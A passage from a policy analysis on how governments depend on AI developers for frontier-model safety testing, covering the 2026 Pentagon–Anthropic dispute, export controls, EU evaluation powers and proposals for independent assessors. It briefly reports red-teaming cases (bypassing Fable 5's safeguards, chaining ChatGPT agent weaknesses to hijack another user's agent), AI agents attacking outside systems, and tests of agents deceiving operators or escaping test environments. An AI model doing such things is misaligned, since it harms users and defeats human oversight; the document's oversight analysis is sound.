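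4. Developers want some of what it produces and can't get it elsewhere, so they have a reason to keep supplying the rest.

The first two steps are only partly true. Some general research, such as experiments on open-weight models and the UK institute's mathematical work on alignment, needs nothing from a developer because it doesn't use an unreleased model. A secret test of a model's nuclear knowledge is the most specialised work of all, but it is useless without the model. So whether the work examines a closed model affects a government's dependence more than how specialised the work is. The fourth step is sound for nuclear knowledge but weak for resilience planning, since a developer gains little when a town's water supply is better protected.

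The opposing argument is that specialising makes the dependence permanent:

1. Dividing the work pays only while both sides keep exchanging what they produce.
2. A government that specialises stops building the skills it would need if the exchange ended.
3. Replacing the developer's contribution therefore becomes more costly every year.
4. The developer's threat to withdraw becomes stronger as a result, even if the government never needs anything new.

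The first step follows from the invented example, in which a government specialised, lost the exchange, and was left with assessments but no experiments. The second step isn't inevitable, because a government can maintain its skills by doing a little general research. But skills don't adequately replace access, as Britain discovered in September 2026.

The UK institute is the broadest of the government testers, and it helped to attack the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before that model's release in June. Yet ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1 to test before the launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had access. The much smaller US centre belongs to a government that had restricted Anthropic's models three months earlier. That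 leverage may explain the difference in access, but one case can't establish this. Still, a broad and capable institute can lose access, so general research alone can't remedy dependence on developers.

### What open-weight models do and don't solve

Anyone can test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, so a government can learn what anyone can now do with the model, which is most of what a hospital or a power company needs to know.

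But measuring how far the model trails the best closed ones also requires scores for American models. Without the developers' help, the US centre would have had to use the public versions, whose filters would have made the lag look shorter than it was. It would also have had no scores for unreleased models.

Open-weight models let a government study widely available AI abilities without developers' permission, but it still needs their permission to study new abilities before they spread.

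### Whose computer and whose model?

The government supplied the questions and expertise for the NNSA's tests of Claude. But to use its classified knowledge in those tests, the agency depended on Anthropic for the model and on another company for a commercial cloud cleared for secret work.

Los Alamos has since shown that a government can host a developer's models itself. In August 2025 the laboratory began running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to NNSA (2025). The machine had moved to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories share it. Their planned work included studying how plutonium ages and checking protections against biological threats.

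A government that hosts its own copy of a model can keep running tests on it, but has to ask the developer for each new model. OpenAI probably can't switch off a copy on a closed network as it could close a customer's account. It can still decline to supply the next model, and a copy that was among the best in August 2025 is now far behind.

The laboratories also use commercial models as everyday tools. OpenAI's models had hundreds of applications across the national laboratories by 2025. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, when the president banned it in February 2026.

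### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The quotations come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

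In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company agree by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. According to a Washington Post account that Salem cited, the dispute had escalated over whether, in a hypothetical nuclear attack, the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States.

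About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once but the Pentagon had six months, while MeriTalk described a six-month phase-out for agencies using the products "at various levels". Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

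OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Those terms sound close to what Anthropic had wanted, though the contract's wording could make a large difference.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

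Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked parts of the ban in March and struck down one designation on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought was inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

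The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that having Claude in its systems was a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law for suppliers that might secretly sabotage a product or steal data, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

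By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. It could do this within months because another developer's model can do much the same office or intelligence work. Testers can't switch in the same way. If the NNSA wants to know whether Claude can help someone design a weapon, it has to test Claude, not a model made by OpenAI.

### What happened to the testing

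The latest public information about nuclear testing is from March and concerns the Energy Department's review of its contracts with Anthropic. The department doesn't appear to have published the outcome. At the end of June, Anthropic listed the agencies it had worked with over the previous ten weeks on the approach behind Executive Order 14409. It named the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices, but not the Energy Department. This is weak evidence that the department and Anthropic have stopped working together, because Anthropic also listed unnamed "relevant national security agencies" and the order is mainly about hacking.

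If Anthropic and the NNSA had stopped working together, the harm would have been gradual. Anthropic could have kept using the NNSA's list of indicators and the classifier it had already built, but it would have lost the agency's judgement of each new model. The NNSA would have kept its secrets and test questions but would have known less and less about what current versions of Claude could do.

Anthropic's agreement with the US centre survived. Politico reported that in April the centre was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's new Mythos model despite the president's order, although Reuters couldn't confirm it (Rajan (2026), in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*). When the centre announced its renegotiated agreements in May, a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal (2026) warned that the Pentagon dispute might still complicate Anthropic's. But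 in June the centre tested the safeguards on Fable 5.

Officials may have decided that examining a product for dangers was different from using it. But the ban didn't end ordinary use either. Other agencies were still using Fable and Mythos in August, according to TechSpot, and even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos. The simplest explanation is that Mythos was too good at hacking for the government to ignore.

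The dispute supports part of each argument. Specialised testers kept their access when a president tried to cut all ties, because both sides wanted the testing to continue. But the threat to the exchange came from the government itself, a risk that the usual account of dependence omits. A testing programme can lose its supplier because of an unrelated quarrel over military contracts.

### Did the government require Anthropic to suspend a model?

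In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service referred to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model". That description is right in substance but leaves out two details.

The order of 12 June covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. It applied only to foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off all of them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not itself demand a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone.

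A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government hadn't published the text when lawyers analysed the order in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so the details come mainly from Anthropic. In a later letter to the company, the commerce secretary referred to "license requirements", which suggests the order let Anthropic apply for permission to serve foreigners.

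The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The administration was also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). If that was the main concern, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address it.

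The order also hurt people the government would have wanted to help. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the order cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. A government that relies on a developer in another country also depends on that country's government.

### What developers need from governments

Developers depend on governments in several ways, most clearly for access to secret information. Anthropic acknowledged that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes nuclear risks hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

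Government testers also find attacks that a company's engineers miss. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers thought two weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent were useless to an attacker. Researchers working with the US centre combined the weaknesses with a known technique and took over another user's agent half the time.

The national laboratories have data that developers want. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes decades of scientific records and supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions or the decay of materials. Developers are running short of good training data, and these simulations produce data that exist nowhere else. The paper also warns that closer ties give spies more places to attack. Someone who breaks into a shared research system to steal a company's model might also obtain information about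 nuclear work, and officials might mistake an attempted commercial theft for preparation for something worse.

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic stood to lose billions in revenue from the wider ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The company refused the Pentagon's terms anyway.

The threat to its releases had more effect, or at least more followed from it. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. His letter noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, and reserved the right to change the licence requirements. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The same day, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the government:

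- expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards
- technical staff to work alongside government evaluators
- its threat intelligence reports before publication, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks
- a "significant" share of computing for government testing and research.

These promises cover most of what a developer can withhold. Anthropic said they reflected existing work as well as new proposals, so the order didn't produce all of them. It was also easier for the company to agree to more testing, which it had long supported, than to give up its limits on weapons and surveillance. Even so, a developer that needs official approval has a strong reason to make generous promises.

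Anthropic's support also creates a new dependence, however. If the US centre comes to rely on Anthropic's computing and staff, Anthropic can withhold those too. The centre would also find it awkward to publish a harsh report on Anthropic after using the company's computers and engineers to produce it.

### Does needing each other keep a tester honest?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects a bad test result to cost it $30 million in sales, while leaving the testing programme would cost it $10 million in reputation. It would then gain by leaving. Now suppose it also has $200 million in government contracts and thinks leaving would create a one in five chance of losing them. That adds $40 million to the expected cost of leaving, bringing it to $50 million, so the developer stays. Mutual dependence can therefore protect access, as it seems to have done for the testing of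 Mythos.

An agency that uses a model every day may not want its own testers to find the model unsafe. A developer with large contracts at stake may accept a finding it believes is wrong. In both cases the testing continues, but the results become less reliable in a way outsiders can't see.

The return of Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government's technical judgement is independent. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US centre had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". They may well be, but the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which was negotiating with Anthropic and was about to lift the controls it had imposed. The public learned the verdict from the company, without the test results, so nobody outside could judge whether the centre had reached it on technical grounds alone.

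Testers would be better protected if the officials who buy models or approve releases had no say over test results, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction.

### Independence from companies and from politics

Two former officials who didn't want to be named told the Associated Press that the White House had asked officials at the US centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to a story ABC News carried in November 2026. This fits an account from The Information, relayed by Reuters in October, that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior officials due to move to the White House were to report to them. Cairncross had also reportedly been involved in June's order to stop publishing.

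The White House said the move was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That is plausible, since several agencies had a part in the testing framework of August 2026. Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre would benefit from both. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

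The centre's leadership had already proved unstable. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and forced him out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The reason for Burns's removal isn't public. But if having worked at a company the president dislikes can get a director removed, the centre will find it harder to hire from the few places where people learn how frontier models work.

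Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that officials might also use the findings against a company that has fallen out with the president, or ignore results in its favour. A government tester that takes no money from developers can still face both kinds of pressure. Secrecy makes them worse, because nobody can compare an altered report with the original.

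A second government could provide a check, as happened when British and American tests of GLM-5.2 produced matching results. But neither government needed permission to test that model. The British testers couldn't run their own check on Mythos 5.1, a closed American model, before its release.

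## What would reduce the dependence

The UK institute had no legal right to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Since August 2026, the European Union has had a law that can require developers to give its testers access to their models. Governments could also buy their own computers, keep outside experts on call, pay assessors who take no money from developers, and share tests with their allies.

### Europe's power to evaluate

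The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act if the company's documents don't settle the question. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks to, for example, public health or security. *Article 92*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the office to consult a board of member states first and, when it asks for access, to set a deadline and state the fines for refusing. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that these fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

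The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what the Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- access to the machines that host it
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs.

The developer must also remove any constraint that would seriously hinder the evaluation, which should include safeguards that make the model refuse test questions. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs of what the testers do. This protects the test, because a developer that could read the questions could train its next model on them.

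On paper, this removes a government's dependence on developers' consent for access, safeguards-off versions and hosting. Whether it works before a model's release, when access is most valuable, is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the implementing regulation lets it block a model from the market in urgent cases, so the Commission may read its powers broadly. But a developer could contest a request for an unreleased model, and the dispute could easily outlast the few weeks before launch.

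The Commission also has few people to do the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Unlike American testers, the Commission has a general right to access models, but it has no weapons laboratories or spies of its own and cannot draw on nuclear secrets as they can.

Access also doesn't show an evaluator how a developer reached its conclusions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena would have them disclose these decisions in a standard public format, without telling them what to decide. Disclosure would take little effort and would help testers see which questions a company had never asked.

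### How Europe has used the power so far

In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments to simplify the Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). The amendments left the power to evaluate models in place, since the Commission issued its detailed rules for using that power a month later.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after AI agents from OpenAI had attacked outside computer systems, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

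*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result. It also summarises an open letter that urged the EU to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The letter suggests that no evaluation had begun, or at least none that was publicly known. Its signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

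### American bills and a British promise

The most direct American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would make the energy secretary set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Modern Action, a website that summarises bills. That is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a month. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and couldn't deploy a covered system without following the programme's rules. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

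The bill would end the American testers' dependence on consent, and the Energy Department already has the nuclear expertise for the tests that only a government can run. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money. A fixed computing threshold would also miss a growing number of dangerous models, because developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computing.

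In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against burdensome rules, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Democrats won both chambers in November. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes first.

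Other proposals would give the government less direct access to models:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, proposes audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
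- A House committee advanced a bill in June to put the US centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't by itself stop the informal reporting to the White House that PBS News described.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes closest to a division of labour based on comparative advantage. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups to then test the models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Outside testers might be better suited to testing whether AI agents deceive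 their operators or escape from test environments. The framework isn't yet a bill, and its penalties are undecided.

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, the UK institute still relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American developer might then launch there late or not at all. The EU can impose such a condition more easily because its market is much larger.

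### Would compulsion end cooperation?

Developers now give testers some things that a law can't easily compel, such as a frank explanation of why a safeguard failed. A company that fears a fine may send every answer through its lawyers and volunteer nothing. It may also avoid looking for problems that it would have to report.

There is little evidence yet on whether this happens. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, described the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative", but the Office could not enforce the rules until then. In the United States, Anthropic offered more access, staff and computing after the government restricted its models in June. This suggests that pressure doesn't always end cooperation, though promising more help doesn't show that a company is being candid.

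Voluntary cooperation also has weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, a coalition that included the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted mandatory, independent audits.

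A law can also leave room for informal help. Article 92 lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards before demanding access. American aviation goes further by separating candid reporting from enforcement. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish unintentional violations reported this way. Britain could likewise give a regulator the power to demand access and leave the testing to the UK institute. Developers would then have less reason to treat the institute's researchers as enforcers.

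### A government's own computers and staff

A right of access is of little use to a government that can't run a model securely or understand the results. The Federation of American Scientists proposed an enlarged US centre, CAISI+, that would also handle emergencies and have its own secure computing. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

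| Body | Yearly budget | Cost over five years, including setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US centre | $10 million | $50 million |
| UK institute | About $80 million | About $400 million |
| CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million | $490 million to $1.05 billion |

The British figure is based on the Associated Press's comparison of the two budgets. The five-year totals assume that budgets stay the same.

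The chips are a small part of the difficulty. The plan cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, since testing a model takes far less computing than training it. Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, has at least five times as many. Security is harder, because a government that holds a copy of a model's weights gives thieves a second place to steal them from. The plan therefore calls for a facility with no connection to outside networks and enough protection to resist the most capable foreign intelligence services. Without one, it concludes, the risk of theft would be too high for the centre to host a model's weights.

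Such a facility would let testers run secret questions without using a company's cloud, but like Los Alamos, they would still have to ask the developer for each new model. Britain already spends as much as the cheaper version of CAISI+ would, but it couldn't test Mythos 5.1. The plan suggests that the White House examine whether existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act, could provide access for safety tests.

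Public pay is another obstacle. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers five times as much or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. But the same proposal notes that many leading industry researchers have sought university posts at much lower salaries so that they could choose their own problems and publish. The UK institute's hiring suggests that a government can attract such people too without matching company pay for everyone, as long as it offers enough to those who want to do public work.

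People who come from developers may still own shares in them or hope to return. Banning people with recent industry experience would avoid this conflict but exclude many of those who know current models best. The EU has a softer rule for the outside experts it appoints under Article 92. The Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must declare their interests. Neither requirement disqualifies anyone automatically, so the rule's effect depends on how strictly officials apply it.

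### Experts on call

Keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll for a crisis that may never come would be expensive. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposed calling in outside specialists when an emergency begins, such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

American government hiring is too slow for that. Even the faster routes into government usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several more months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take over a year. One programme lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profits but excludes companies. Another lets agencies appoint private experts as consultants, but these consultants can't do work that regular employees already do.

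LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. Members would keep their ordinary jobs but get clearances in advance and train together, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The government could also put contractors on retainer so officials could call on them immediately. This would be simpler, but LawAI doubts it could supply every kind of expert.

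A reserve reduces dependence on developers' staff only during a crisis, because routine testing needs people all year. It also leaves the government relying on employers to release their staff, and a developer whose model has just been stolen will want to keep its best security engineers.

Conflicts of interest are harder to manage for temporary crisis staff than for permanent employees. Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. A Google engineer assigned to an incident at Google would have a stake in the outcome, and one assigned to an incident at OpenAI would see a competitor's secrets. Academics and non-profit researchers would avoid much of this problem, though they usually know less about how a particular company's systems work.

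### Assessors without developer money

In an October 2026 paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard for its classified tests and judges models by it. As a remedy, Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities, companies or non-profit bodies run these centres for the government under long-term contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

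Under Liu's plan, a centre would assess the model and federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar procedure to approve cloud services. The candidates for the centre's role have secure buildings and technical staff, so the extra cost should be modest. However, another step would take up some of the 30 days available for testing.

These centres can't freely take outside work, so they depend on the government's money rather than developers'. Several of Liu's candidates already work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, and a centre that contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. A second group of experts could still catch technical errors. To protect assessors from political pressure, Congress could require the NSA to explain itself to the oversight committees whenever it overruled one.

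A new centre could be built around AI from the start. The National AI Laboratory proposal would put one under the Commerce Department, where it could pay more than the civil service. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For comparison, the Software Engineering Institute has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up, so existing ones are the better choice for testing models due out soon.

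Assessors of either kind still need access to the models. The AI Office is exploring giving independent evaluators long-term, employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. Hungary has proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside developers, according to Martino Lena.

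Evaluators working inside a company could notice a problem that nobody outside would have known to ask about. They could also come to see things as their hosts do, so the workshop may consider rotating them and requiring a cooling-off period. It will also discuss when a developer may delay or redact their findings, because if the company can do so freely, the public will depend on it almost as much as before.

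### Sharing tests among allies

Governments can save money by sharing test methods and partly replace lost access by sharing results. Suppose each of two governments gets early access to 80% of new frontier models. If developers' refusals to one government are unrelated to their refusals to the other, at least one government will see 96% of the models. But a developer may refuse both for the same reason, which would reduce the gain. Sharing results might have helped Britain with Mythos 5.1, if the American testers' agreements with Anthropic allowed it.

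Cooperation has been easiest when no developer's permission was needed. In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, Japan, the EU and the United States, formed a network of government AI safety institutes. For their first joint exercise, they tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. With closed models, testers have to protect trade secrets as well as state secrets. The EU's rules forbid the Commission from disclosing business secrets obtained in enforcement proceedings, so Britain can't count on learning what the Commission finds.

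Tests of AI models on nuclear weapons may be easier to share with Britain than with other allies. The two countries have exchanged information on nuclear weapons design under a treaty since 1958. If the treaty covers the test questions, British weapons scientists could check the NNSA's results. They would be more independent than a second American laboratory because they don't work for the American government, although Britain's reliance on American help with its own weapons might make them reluctant to disagree.

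Allies can exchange methods and results, but each should keep some test questions to itself. If they all used the same questions, they would all miss the same dangers, and one leak would spoil every country's test. Keeping some questions separate also lets one country's results check another's, as happened with GLM-5.2.
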